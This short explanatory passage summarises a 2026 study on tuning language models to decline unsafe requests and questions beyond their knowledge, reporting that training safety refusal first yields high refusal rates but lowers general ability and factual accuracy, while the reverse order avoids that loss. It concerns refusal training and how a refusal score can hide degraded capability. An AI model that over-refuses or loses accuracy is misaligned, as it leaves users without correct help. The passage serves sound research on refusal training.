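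A model can score well on refusal even when tuning has damaged its other abilities. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports experiments in which models were tuned to decline both unsafe requests and questions beyond their knowledge. Teaching safety first and limits of knowledge second produced high rates of safety refusal but substantially reduced the models' general ability and factual accuracy. The opposite order also taught both kinds of refusal, without that loss.
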